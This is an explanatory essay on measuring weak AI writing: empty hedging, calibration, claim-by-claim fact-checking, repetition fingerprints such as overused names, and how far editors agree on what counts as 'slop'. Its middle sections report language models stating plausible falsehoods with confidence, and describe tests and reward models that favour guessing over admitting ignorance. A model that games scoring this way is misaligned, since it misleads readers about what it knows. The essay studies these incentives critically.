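A hedge lowers the confidence that a sentence expresses, and a booster such as "proven" raises it. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) describes both as ordinary tools that academic authors use to show how firmly they hold a claim. Removing a hedge can therefore make a sentence less accurate.

Suppose researchers have run three small trials of a migraine drug, and patients had fewer attacks in two of them. A careful writer might say:

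- "The drug may reduce migraines, since two of three small trials found fewer attacks."

An editor who dislikes hedges could shorten this to "The drug reduces migraines," but three small trials can't establish that. The word "may" is needed because the uncertainty is real, and the rest of the sentence gives the reason for it.

Now take a different draft about the same drug:

- "The drug may potentially offer certain benefits to some patients in some cases."

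Almost no result could prove this wrong, since it would be true if a single patient felt slightly better once. A useful rewrite is "In two of three small trials, patients who took the drug had fewer attacks." That sentence is cautious without a hedge because it gives the exact result and shows how little evidence there is.

A reader can tell the two drafts apart by asking what result would contradict each one. Several large trials that found no effect would count against the careful version but not the empty one. The same question helps in judging limits on a claim's scope. In "water boils at 100°C at sea level", the phrase "at sea level" makes the claim more precise and easier to test, so it does not weaken it.

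Hedging can also make settled facts sound uncertain. "Some experts suggest that smoking may be linked to lung cancer" is specific enough to test, but it implies that experts still disagree about a link they settled decades ago. The writer should say that smoking causes lung cancer.

Bakhshi (2026) tried to measure a similar distinction in *Saying More Than They Know*. The paper separates "genuine" markers, such as "may" or a phrase that points to evidence, from "performed hesitancy", which sounds uncertain without tying the doubt to anything. It compares 75 essays by human experts, 75 by other human writers and 75 by four language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

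| Markers per 100 sentences | Human experts | Other human writers | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 28 | 18 | 24 |
| Performed hesitancy | 6 | 6 | 11 |

The models used about twice as much empty hedging as either human group. They also left 24% of their essays open-ended, with phrases such as "remains an open question", compared with 3% for the experts. The models' essays had enough genuine hedging, so the problem was the empty hedging they added.

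The prompts told the models to "engage honestly with uncertainty". Bakhshi thinks this instruction reduced performed hesitancy, but it could just as easily have increased it. A language model can do the labelling, but Bakhshi did not formally test its labels against human ones. The scheme also classifies wording without checking evidence, so a writer who adds "some studies suggest" with no studies in mind could get credit for a genuine marker.

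### Counting hedge words

Software can count words like "may" far more easily than it can judge whether they belong, and the count depends on which words are listed. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), a study of medical notes, combined two existing lists into a lexicon of 536 hedging terms. Three reviewers judged that 386 of the terms made a statement less certain, 46 made it more certain and 104 did neither. The lexicon included "definitely" and "always", so a program that only counted its terms would record some very confident sentences as hedged.

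A high count of hedging terms does not identify AI writing either. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared the advice that people and models gave to quiz-takers. The people used hedging terms roughly 40% more often. This does not contradict Bakhshi's result, because quiz advice differs from an essay and the quiz study did not separate useful hedges from empty ones.

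Hedging has become rarer in machine-learning research since language models arrived. *SciZoom* (2026) counted words such as "might" and "suggest" in paper abstracts and found that they fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words, a drop of 22.8%. Assertive words such as "prove" and "demonstrate" hardly changed. *SciZoom* describes this as consistent with AI tools removing caution from people's drafts.

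There are other possible causes. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* reviews a study of 2,652 articles in the journal *Science*, which found that hedging was already declining between 1997 and 2021 and linked the trend to more promotional scientific writing. Neither word count shows whether the missing hedges were useful.

### Checking one claim at a time

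Unsupported confidence means stating a claim more firmly than its evidence allows. To find it, a checker has to compare claims with evidence, and a paragraph usually contains several claims that may have different answers. *DecMetrics* (2025) describes the standard procedure:

1. Split the text into atomic claims, each stating a single fact.
2. Check every claim against outside sources.
3. Combine the results, for example as the share of claims that the sources support.

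According to *ElementCheck* (2026), FActScore (2023) was the first method to apply this approach to long texts. The approach is precise but requires many searches, because a long article contains many claims and each one must be searched separately.

*TriQua* (2026) gives a language model detailed rules for splitting a text into claims to check. If a text states that critics found a film thrilling, the claim to check is that critics praised it, since no source can establish that a film is thrilling. A negated claim must keep its "not." Phrases such as "here is the summary" don't count as claims because they contain no information about the world.

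The score can also depend on how a checker splits the text into claims. For example, the sentence "Marie Curie, a physicist born in Warsaw, won Nobel Prizes in 1903 and 1912" contains one error, because Curie won her second prize in 1911. One checker might count four claims (she was a physicist, was born in Warsaw, won a prize in 1903 and won another in 1912) and score the sentence 75%. Another might count two claims, one covering the biographical details and one covering the prizes, and score it 50%. Scores for two texts are therefore comparable only if the same method produced both.

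*DecMetrics* points out that splitting a text into claims can change its meaning. If the original says a drug "may" reduce migraines and the extracted claim says that it does, the checker will test something the writer never asserted. A text can also get a high factuality score while containing little information. "Watering plays a key role in plant health" will pass any check, so an article made entirely of such sentences could score 100%.

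### Calibration

The share of claims that are correct is more informative when considered alongside how confidently the writer stated them. Calibration is the match between the two. For example, when a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on about 70% of those days.

Suppose two writers each make ten claims, and readers take a flat statement as 100% certain and "may" as 60%. The first writer states all ten claims flatly, and seven are true. The second writes "may" in all ten, although nine are settled facts and only the tenth, which turns out to be false, is in doubt.

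| | First writer | Second writer |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 100% | 60% |
| Claims that hold | 70% | 90% |
| Gap | 30 points too confident | 30 points too cautious |

The gaps are equal, but they harm readers in different ways. The first writer's readers will believe three false claims. The second writer's readers may waste time checking nine claims that nobody doubts, or may start ignoring the hedges and miss the one that mattered.

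Calibration alone is not enough, either. If the first writer put "there is a 70% chance that" before every claim, the stated confidence would match the accuracy, but readers still could not tell which three claims to distrust. The writer needs to state the seven true claims plainly and correct, remove or qualify the other three. Ten claims are also a small sample. If a writer gets seven of ten right, a standard 95% confidence interval for long-run accuracy runs from about 40% to 89%.

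A website that deducts a point for every hedge would reward false confidence. If one writer states three weak claims as fact and another writes "may" ten times when only one is warranted, the first loses nothing and the second loses ten points. If the first writer then admits that the three claims are uncertain, the improved article loses three points and ranks below the misleading original. The second writer can recover all ten points by deleting every "may", including the warranted one.

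A rule that awards a point for every hedge has the opposite flaw. It gives the second writer's article the top score, and the first writer can match that score by adding "may" to all ten claims without checking any of them, which leaves readers with an article that expresses the same doubt about everything. Neither rule depends on evidence, so a writer can satisfy either one without learning anything about the subject.

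Language models prompted to grade text, called LLM judges, can create the same incentive even when nobody writes such a rule. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested these judges on answers containing phrases that changed how certain the answers sounded but not whether they were correct. Most judges marked such answers down, particularly when the phrases expressed doubt. The effect was smaller in larger models, so it may be weaker in current ones.

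Training with reward models can encourage both unsupported confidence and vagueness. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate training examples often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones, and reward models, which learn to predict those ratings, then score such answers higher. Some reward models also give higher scores to vague answers.

### Tests that reward guessing

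In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace much unsupported confidence to how developers test their models. They define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence.

Some errors begin in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but arbitrary facts such as a stranger's birthday follow none. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, a newly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage that answer.

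A typical test rewards guessing because it gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. If a model has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero. Even a birthday picked at random has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some credit, though possibly less than for a fair answer containing made-up information.

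OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the effect with two of the company's own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two rows below apply penalties to the published figures:

| Per 100 questions | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| No answer | 1 | 52 |
| Score if errors cost nothing | 24 | 22 |
| Score if each error costs 1 point | −51 | −4 |
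| Score if each error costs 3 points | −201 | −56 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, although it made almost three times as many errors as the other model. When it answered, it was right about 24% of the time, compared with 46% for the other model. Deducting a point or more for each wrong answer reverses the ranking. But under that penalty, a model that refused every question would score zero and beat both, so a penalty set too high can reward models for not answering.

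The right penalty depends on how sure a model ought to be before it answers. If an error costs L points, guessing earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than L / (1 + L). A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, and a penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

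An updated version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature*. It recommends "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question. A model can then guess freely in a quiz and decline to answer when errors are heavily penalized.

Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple safeguard on four models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. This reduced both wrong and right answers on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it.

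The arithmetic shows that the usual scoring favours guessing, but the study did not compare models trained under both scoring systems, so it does not establish how much of the overconfidence in published AI text comes from test scores. SimpleQA questions also have one short answer, whereas someone writing an article can leave out a doubtful detail or qualify it. Scoring those choices would require checking each claim.

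Some models guess even when told they can decline to answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about 200 invented species of microbe and told them they could answer "NA". Any classification was therefore unsupported, but the models gave one in 33.6% of cases. The rate ranged from 92% for a small version of Llama 3.2 to 0.5% for gpt-5-nano, so even a small model can usually avoid unsupported answers.

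### Can readers trust a model's hedges?

The example of the two writers assumed that "may" means 60%. Readers disagree about what such words mean, so researchers have to estimate a number for each one to calculate calibration. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) had a model put each hedging phrase into 20 sentences that nobody could verify, which kept factual knowledge from affecting the ratings. Repeated scoring produced up to 180 ratings per phrase, and the researchers fitted a range of values to them instead of a single figure.

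Assigning a probability to the word "probably" is useful only if the writer uses the word consistently. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model's expressions of confidence may reflect a learned style and reveal little about its knowledge.

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested word choice directly. They gave nine models sets of simulated predictions, such as the chance of a flood, and asked them to pick one of seven phrases from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models also had to describe how certain each prediction was. This is separate from likelihood, because a forecast can put the chance of a flood at 50% based on very little data or a great deal.

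The models usually chose the same phrase when given the same data again, but they sometimes gave a stronger phrase to a lower probability, and they did much worse at describing certainty. Supplying the key statistics, so the models had nothing to calculate, did not solve the problem. Most of the nine models were small, though one was GPT-5.4. The scoring checked only whether stronger phrases went with higher numbers, so a model with a perfect score could still use "likely" for probabilities that most people would call low.

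A model might use hedges differently from people but still use them consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions. They asked each model the same question several times and measured how often the new answers contradicted a sentence in the original. If two out of ten did, they put the model's confidence in that sentence at 80%. They then averaged each model's confidence across the sentences containing a given hedge.

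The averages for different hedges were close together, and they shifted between tasks. For GPT-5, a hedge's average was off by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1 when new questions came from the same task, and by 0.26 when they came from another. For most models, the hedges seemed to rank in a similar order across tasks, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. After Liu and Cohan removed the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for one model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 0.88 to 0.27.

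For most of these models, the presence of a hedge is some indication of confidence, but the choice between "perhaps" and "probably" is a much weaker one. Confidence here also measures only how reliably a model repeats itself. A model that has learned a popular myth may give the same wrong answer every time, and by this measure that answer would need no hedge.

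## Repetition and stock phrases

Seven of the 19 experts Shaib and colleagues surveyed complained about repetition. It can occur within one text, across many texts from the same model, or in the structure of sentences that share few words. A measure designed for one kind can miss the others.

### Three ways to measure repetition

The simplest measure of repetition in a single text is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "The fern needs water. The fern needs light" has eight words, five of them different, so its ratio is 0.625. Longer texts score lower because common words recur, so researchers often calculate the ratio for every stretch of, say, 500 words and average the results. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) combines this average with several related measures, including the share of different two-word and three-word sequences.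 None of these measures account for whether the repetition is useful. A recipe may need to repeat the word "flour", and replacing it with various synonyms would improve the score but not the recipe.

A story can also score well on all these measures while its heroine has the same name as the heroines of a hundred other stories. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, measure this as the probability that two characters picked at random from a collection share a name:

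Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here cᵢ is the number of characters with a particular name, N is the number of characters in the collection, and the sum covers every name. If four of ten characters are called Elara, two are called Elias and the rest have unique names, the result is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (10 × 9), or about 16%. The average for 19 models was 7.3%. Because the measure needs no list of suspicious names, it works in any language and can find repeated names that nobody thought to look for.

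Templatedness is the reuse of the same sentence structures with different words. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) replaces each word with its part of speech and looks for recurring sequences of four to eight parts of speech. "A vibrant tapestry of cultures" and "a delicate balance of flavours" both consist of an article, an adjective, a noun, a preposition and another noun. A sequence counts as a template if it appears often enough for the size of the collection. In a set of film reviews, the researchers kept the 100 most common sequences, the rarest of which appeared four times. Ordinary phrases such as "a small cup of tea" fit the same pattern, so a template count means little without one from comparable human writing.

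### How Antislop builds a fingerprint

Paech and colleagues make that comparison with human writing for words and short phrases. Their method has four steps:

1. A model writes 2,000 pieces in response to creative-writing prompts from Reddit.
2. Software counts each word, two-word phrase and three-word phrase. It drops very common words from the phrases, so "heart hammered against her ribs" becomes "heart hammered ribs".
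3. The software divides each pattern's frequency in the model's text by its frequency in human text. The human figures come from a general word-frequency database for single words, and from Reddit stories and out-of-copyright books for phrases.
4. The 120 words, 40 two-word phrases and 40 three-word phrases with the highest ratios form the model's "slop fingerprint". A pattern must appear in response to at least three prompts, which stops one long story from putting its heroine's name on the list.

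These are some of the highest ratios for gemma-3-12b, a small Google model:

| Pattern | Frequency in model text ÷ frequency in human text |
|---|---|
| Elara | 85,513 |
| unsettlingly | 3,833 |
| heart hammered ribs | 1,192 |
| voice trembling slightly | 731 |
| said voice devoid | 693 |
| felt profound sense | 550 |

Paech and colleagues found similarly high ratios in Mistral-small-3.2 and Llama-3.3-70B. The ratio for sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y" was much lower, at 6.3 in some models. They give qwen3-4b as an example of a model that overuses the construction.

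Fingerprints from different models overlap. Of 67 models, 98.5% had "flickered" on their word list, and 68.7% had "voice barely whisper" on their phrase list. The fingerprints still differ enough to separate families of models, and stylistic differences also appear outside fiction. Scientific American describes a test that measured the stylistic distance between texts about diabetes. A sample of ChatGPT's texts had a distance of 0.92 from ChatGPT's whole collection and 1.49 from Gemini's.

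A very high ratio of model use to human use often reflects how rare a word is in human writing more than how often the model uses it. The ratio is undefined if the word never appears in the human text, so Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, adds 0.5 to each count. Juzek had GPT-4.1-mini complete 100,000 English news sentences and compared its endings with the originals. "Additionally" appeared in 421 of the model's endings and none of the human ones, for a ratio of 421.5 / 0.5, or 843. "Emphasize" appeared in 5,180 and 16, for a ratio of about 314. The model used "emphasize" in about twelve times as many endings as "additionally", even though the ratio for "emphasize" was less than half as high.

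### Why one text seldom reveals the pattern

If a model uses a phrase 40 times per million words and people use it 0.05 times, the model uses it 800 times as often. But a 500-word text by the model will contain the phrase only 0.02 times on average (40 × 500 / 1,000,000), so about 98% of such texts will not contain it. A reader is therefore unlikely to notice the overuse from one text, but would see the phrase about 40 times in 2,000 texts.

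A full fingerprint is more useful than a single phrase. If a list had 200 phrases, all as common as this one, a 500-word text by the model would contain four of them on average, compared with 0.005 in a human text of the same length. Real phrases vary widely in frequency, and these figures hold only for the model and kind of writing used to build the list.

A smaller relative increase in an expression's use can be much easier to notice if the expression was already common. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) counted "rather than" in research papers on language processing. Its rate in 2026 was only about seven times the 2019 rate, but the average 2026 paper used it eight times. Two of the researchers judged sample sentences without knowing the year, and each was annoyed by roughly one 2026 use in ten. They estimate that about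 half of 2026 papers contain at least one use that would annoy a given judge, compared with at most about 1% of 2019 papers.

### Suppressing the phrases

A language model writes one token at a time, so a crude way to ban a phrase is to forbid its first token. But if a model splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning the word this way also blocks every other word that starts with the token "cat".

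The Antislop sampler waits until a whole banned pattern has appeared. It then deletes the pattern, goes back to the pattern's first token and lowers that token's probability:

new probability = old probability × 10^(−10s)

The strength s ranges from 0, which allows the pattern freely, to 1, which effectively bans it. The model then picks again from the tokens whose probability is still at least a set fraction of the highest.

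Intermediate strengths allow a banned word where nothing else fits. In an example from Paech and colleagues, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving and the model begins "The art of tapestry". A strength of 0.2 reduces the probability of "tapestry" from 0.99 to 0.0099. The next candidate, "mural", has a probability of 0.0005, which is about 5% of 0.0099. This is below the example's 10% cutoff, so "tapestry" stays.

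When set to ban the listed patterns completely, the sampler removed all of them from gemma-3-12b's stories, which scored slightly higher for quality than before. Banning the first token of each pattern instead reduced the score from about 68 to 28 out of 100 when the list had 8,000 patterns. The sampler's main drawback is that it slows generation, by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns and 96% with 8,000, so the same text takes about 3 or 25 times as long. Paech and colleagues describe these as worst cases, since few users would need such long lists.

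Their fine-tuning method, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), avoids the delay by changing the model itself. Whenever the sampler backtracks, it records the rejected token and some plausible alternatives. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for example, training makes "Nadia" and "Freya" more likely than "Elara". The training signal stops when the alternatives are far enough ahead, and a penalty keeps the scores of all other tokens close to their original values. Paech and colleagues compared FTPO with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common way to train models on preferred and rejected outputs:

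| Version of gemma-3-12b | Listed patterns removed | Quality score | Variety of vocabulary (original = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

FTPO removed 89% of the listed patterns from Mistral-Small but only 66% from Llama-3.3-70B. This kind of training damaged Llama more easily, so the researchers changed only its output layer.

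### What successful suppression shows

A text can still be uninformative after an editor removes every listed phrase. In an invented example, a travel article describes an old town as "a vibrant tapestry of cultures and a testament to resilience." An editor with a phrase list might change this to "a lively mix of peoples and proof of how strong they are." The new version would pass the check, but a visitor still wouldn't know who lives there or what they survived.

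The quality scores do not establish whether the stories had more substance. GPT-5 graded the stories on spelling, formatting, coherence, consistency, repetition and overall quality. Only the overall quality score could cover substance, and that score depends on how well an LLM judge can recognise it.

New stock phrases may replace the old ones. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had 20 models write stories in English, Spanish, French and German, then told each model not to use its 20 most common names. Gemma 3 27B switched to "Hemlock", which it used 44 times. A version of Gemma already fine-tuned with Antislop used "Fitzwilliam" 51 times. Llama 3.3 70B seldom named its characters until it received a list of banned names, then named 78 of them "Zorvath".

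Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this displacement the balloon effect, because squeezing a balloon in one place makes it bulge in another. The ban still reduced repetition overall, cutting the chance that two characters shared a name from 7.3% to about 1.6%. But the names became less natural. The share of English characters with a first name found in official US records fell from 52% to 20%. A vaguer instruction to avoid clichéd names did not reduce repetition.

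A method without a fixed list did better. The model writes a story with blanks for the names and proposes five sets of names to fill them. Software rejects any set with a name already too common in the model's earlier stories. This reduced the chance of a shared name to 0.4% and kept most of the real names.

Three readers compared some of these stories with ordinary ones. They preferred the new names in six pairs and the ordinary names in two, with four ties. They judged the ordinary story more creative in seven of the ten pairs that weren't ties. Both results could easily be chance. There is also little reason to expect a large effect, because someone who reads only one story can't tell that others also use the name Elara.

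### The limits of phrase lists

Every list of stock phrases reflects the kind of writing it was drawn from. "Flickered" may be a cliché in a ghost story but the right word in a report on faulty lighting. Paech and colleagues warn that a list for fiction will not suit professional writing. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly note that raw counts can mislead, because technical terms often need repeating and reassurance may suit a conversation about a personal problem. They recommend comparing the text with human writing that has a similar purpose and audience.

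*The Economist* compared its own articles with AI-written versions. According to the magazine's description, quoted in Gruber (2026), it gave models from four companies AI-generated summaries of the articles and asked them to write their own versions without searching the web. This controls for subject and genre, but the human-written texts are all in one magazine's house style.

Lists do not transfer well between languages either. In their study of names, Mozo Quesada and colleagues compared the top-50 lists for each pair of languages and found that, on average, only about 9% of the different names on the two lists appeared on both. They also found that Antislop's fine-tuning halved the dominance of the most common four-word sentence opening in English but did not affect the most common one in Spanish.

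Some people write this way. A romance novelist may have used "her heart hammered against her ribs" for decades, and a ratio calculated from average human writing doesn't account for individual habits. Paech and colleagues acknowledge that suppression could remove legitimate dialects and minority styles, and they recommend that someone check each list before using it. The same caution applies to hand-compiled lists, such as Wikipedia's list of signs of AI writing.

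*Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) concludes that for most such terms, a single appearance is not safe evidence that the author used AI. It would be even weaker evidence of poor quality. An accurate and useful article may contain "delve", and rejecting it for that word would be a false positive.

### Have newer models dropped these habits?

Language models have kept some of their repetitive habits and replaced others. Mozo Quesada and colleagues generated stories in four languages between May and July 2026, and "Elara" was still one of the two most common names in each language. "Elias" was the most common name from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in every language. On average across the models, the most common name accounted for more than a fifth of all characters. Mozo Quesada and colleagues also cite an investigation that traced one model's many stories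 about a man called Elias in a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its later training data. A habit learned from such data could persist for as long as developers reuse the data.

Academic vocabulary has changed more. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) compared models from 2024 and 2026. Words typical of AI-assisted abstracts in 2024, such as the verbs for "contribute" and "emphasize", each appeared in 33% to 77% of abstracts by the 2024 models. The range was 1% to 6% for a 2026 OpenAI model and 6% to 20% for Claude Sonnet 5. Claude overused other words instead, such as a verb meaning "suggest" or "imply", which appeared in 41% of its abstracts and 22% of real ones from 2026. An editor who checked only for the 2024 words would wrongly conclude that stock phrases had nearly disappeared.

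The English word "rather" shows how a new habit can appear. Zamaraeva and colleagues gave models the titles and abstracts of 200 papers from 2019 and asked them to write the rest:

| Uses per 1,000 words | "rather than" | "X, not Y" |
|---|---|---|
| Original papers | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 1.62 | 0.22 |
| GPT-6-sol | 1.98 | 1.23 |

GPT-4o, from 2024, used "rather than" no more often than the human authors did, while GPT-6-sol used it 18 times as often. In a smaller test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 used it about ten times as often as the original papers did. When GPT-6-sol revised its papers after a critical review, its rate for "rather than" fell from 1.98 to 1.84, but its rate for "X, not Y" rose from 1.23 to 1.77. A check for "rather than" alone would record an improvement. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that training on human and AI preferences encourages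 the habit, because raters see one response at a time and don't notice how tiresome it becomes over a whole paper.

### Has human writing absorbed them?

Published text contains more of these patterns than it used to, but much of that text may be AI-written. Juzek took the 20 words that GPT-4.1-mini overused most in each of 34 languages and measured how often they appeared in news writing. Their frequency rose by an average of 15.1% between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, while the frequency of comparison words fell by 4.5%. The overused words became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight.

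The web shows a similar increase. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found that em dashes were about twice as frequent on English-language pages as in 2023, and that constructions such as "it's not just X, it's Y" rose from 0.87 to 2.36 per 10,000 words. These figures cover pages published since ChatGPT's release, and over a third of such pages in July 2026 showed signs of AI authorship. The increase could therefore come entirely from AI text, with no change in how people write.

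Speech is a better test because people seldom use a chatbot to compose casual conversation. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) compared conversational podcasts from before and after 2022, using 34 words associated with AI. The researchers listened to a sample episode of each podcast to check that the speech was unscripted. According to Juzek, the later podcasts used these words more. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) reports a similar finding from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. Researchers there reviewed 740,249 hours of content and found that words such as "delve" and "meticulous" had become more common in everyday conversation. These studies are the strongest evidence that people have picked up some of the vocabulary, although a rise after 2022 does not prove that chatbots caused it. The studies also measured only single words, so they do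 not show whether people have adopted the sentence structures.

Timing also complicates claims about style in general. Axios describes a University of Southern California study in which the diversity of writing styles fell sharply after ChatGPT's release. Wu and colleagues replotted the study's data and found that the pattern varied by source. On Reddit the sharp fall came after the release, but in scientific papers on arXiv the decline began before it. The study also had models rewrite existing texts, which reduced the variation in complexity by 21% to 50%. That experiment shows how AI editing changes a text, but not whether people who write without AI have changed their style.

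Some writers reportedly now avoid words that readers associate with AI, a reaction that *Machine Speech, Human Speech* (Mezeklieva, 2026) investigates. If enough people stopped using "delve" for this reason, its frequency in human writing would fall, and the ratio of its frequency in model output to its frequency in human writing would rise even if models used it as often as before.

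## How far readers agree, and whether software can match them

Researchers can check a measure of padding or repetition only against people's judgments of the same texts. If those people disagree about which texts are slop, no measure can match all of them. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, last revised in October 2026, tests in detail how far people agree.

### How the editors worked

After deriving seven codes from the expert survey, Shaib and colleagues hired three professional copy-editors through the freelance platform Upwork. All three were native English speakers from North America with 15 to 30 years of experience.

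The editors labelled news articles and answers to questions. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro wrote the news articles to fit real headlines from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. Four smaller models answered queries from MS MARCO, a collection of web searches, using source articles supplied with each query.

Each editor worked from a guide that defined slop and gave an example of every fault. They read the full text and answered yes or no on whether it was slop. They then highlighted the faulty passages, gave each one a code and rated how annoying it was. The guide told them to focus on quality and warned that human writing can be sloppy and that AI writing is not always slop. Editors could still answer "no" for a text that contained some slop if the faults were minor.

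### Agreement beyond chance

Two editors who labeled texts at random would still agree some of the time. If each called 35% of the texts slop, both would say "slop" for 12.25% of them (0.35 × 0.35) and "not slop" for 42.25% (0.65 × 0.65), so they would agree on 54.5%.

Cohen's kappa, written κ, measures how far two raters exceed that level. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a study of LLM judges, gives the formula:

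κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of texts on which the raters agree, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. If the two editors agree on 70% of the texts, κ is (0.70 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545), or 0.34. κ is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for anything worse than chance. By a common convention, values from 0.21 to 0.40 count as "fair" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial".

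Kappa can be low even when readers agree on most texts, if one answer is rare. Suppose one editor marks two of 55 texts as lacking density and another marks three, with one text marked by both. They agree on 52 of the 55 texts, or 94.5%. But two editors who mark so few texts would agree on about 91.3% by chance, so kappa is only 0.37.

Shaib and colleagues therefore also report Gwet's AC1. It uses the same formula but estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of texts that the two raters mark. In this example π is about 4.5%, chance agreement is only 8.7%, and AC1 is 0.94. The study reports both values, 0.37 and 0.94, for density and one pair of its editors.

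AC1 is high here because both editors left nearly every text unmarked. Kappa is lower because they agreed on only one of the four texts that either of them marked. Those four texts matter more to a researcher who wants to know whether editors can find thin writing. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) describes the same problem among language models that labelled the same answers. In one category, they had high percentage agreement but low kappa because the labels were so unbalanced.

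### Agreement on the verdict

Each editor called about a third of the news articles slop, but they often disagreed about which ones. The κ and AC1 values below come from the paper. The counts are reconstructed, assuming 44 articles because the paper's percentages for news are all multiples of 1/44. These counts reproduce all six published values.

| Pair | Same verdict | κ | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
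| Editors 1 and 2 | 22 of 44 | −0.15 | 0.12 |
| Editors 1 and 3 | 30 of 44 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Editors 2 and 3 | 26 of 44 | 0.06 | 0.28 |

By these counts, all three editors gave the same verdict on 17 of the 44 articles. If each had called the same number of articles slop but picked them at random, all three would have agreed on about 15.

With so few articles, the values are very imprecise. The best pair's κ of 0.29 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0 to 0.6, so their true agreement could be anywhere from chance to the upper end of "moderate".

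### Agreement on codes and passages

Agreement on individual faults in the news articles was also low by κ, though AC1 varied widely:

| Code | κ | AC1 | Articles with the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.16 | 0.45 | 59% |
| Relevance | 0.14 | 0.22 | 68% |
| Factuality | 0.23 | 0.76 | 30% |
| Bias | 0.11 | 0.67 | 39% |
| Structure | 0.11 | 0.51 | 52% |
| Coherence | 0.13 | 0.39 | 59% |
| Tone | −0.11 | 0.20 | 50% |

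Factuality has the highest values on both measures, which makes sense because editors can look up facts. Tone has the lowest. Shaib and colleagues also used a statistic that gives partial credit when two editors choose overlapping sets of codes. It was 0.45 for factuality and bias together, 0.34 for density and relevance together, and 0.34 for the three style codes together.

These averages combine pairs of editors whose levels of agreement differed widely. Across both kinds of text, Editors 1 and 2 had a κ of 0.51 for factuality, but neither had a κ above 0.02 with Editor 3.

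The editors highlighted 1,712 passages in total. Editor 3 marked an average of 12.6 per news article, compared with 5.9 for Editor 1 and 3.7 for Editor 2. However, all three marked some of the same passages. One was a quotation comparing climate change to "adding steroids to our weather", which they marked because the article attributed it to the wrong person. Another came from an article about expiry dates that mentioned a "secret" code on the packaging twice in similar words.

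Editors who agreed about an article's faults did not always agree on whether it was slop. Editors 1 and 2 had the highest agreement (AC1) of any pair on all seven fault codes, but they agreed least often on the slop verdict. Editors 1 and 3 agreed much less about the faults but most often on the verdict.

The editors may have disagreed because they had different thresholds for calling a whole text slop. Suppose two of them highlight the same four sentences in an article of 20. One would cut those sentences and print the rest, so she answers "no". The other notices that the four sentences contain the article's only explanation of its subject, and answers "yes". Both have followed the guide, which does not specify the number or severity of faults that make a text slop.

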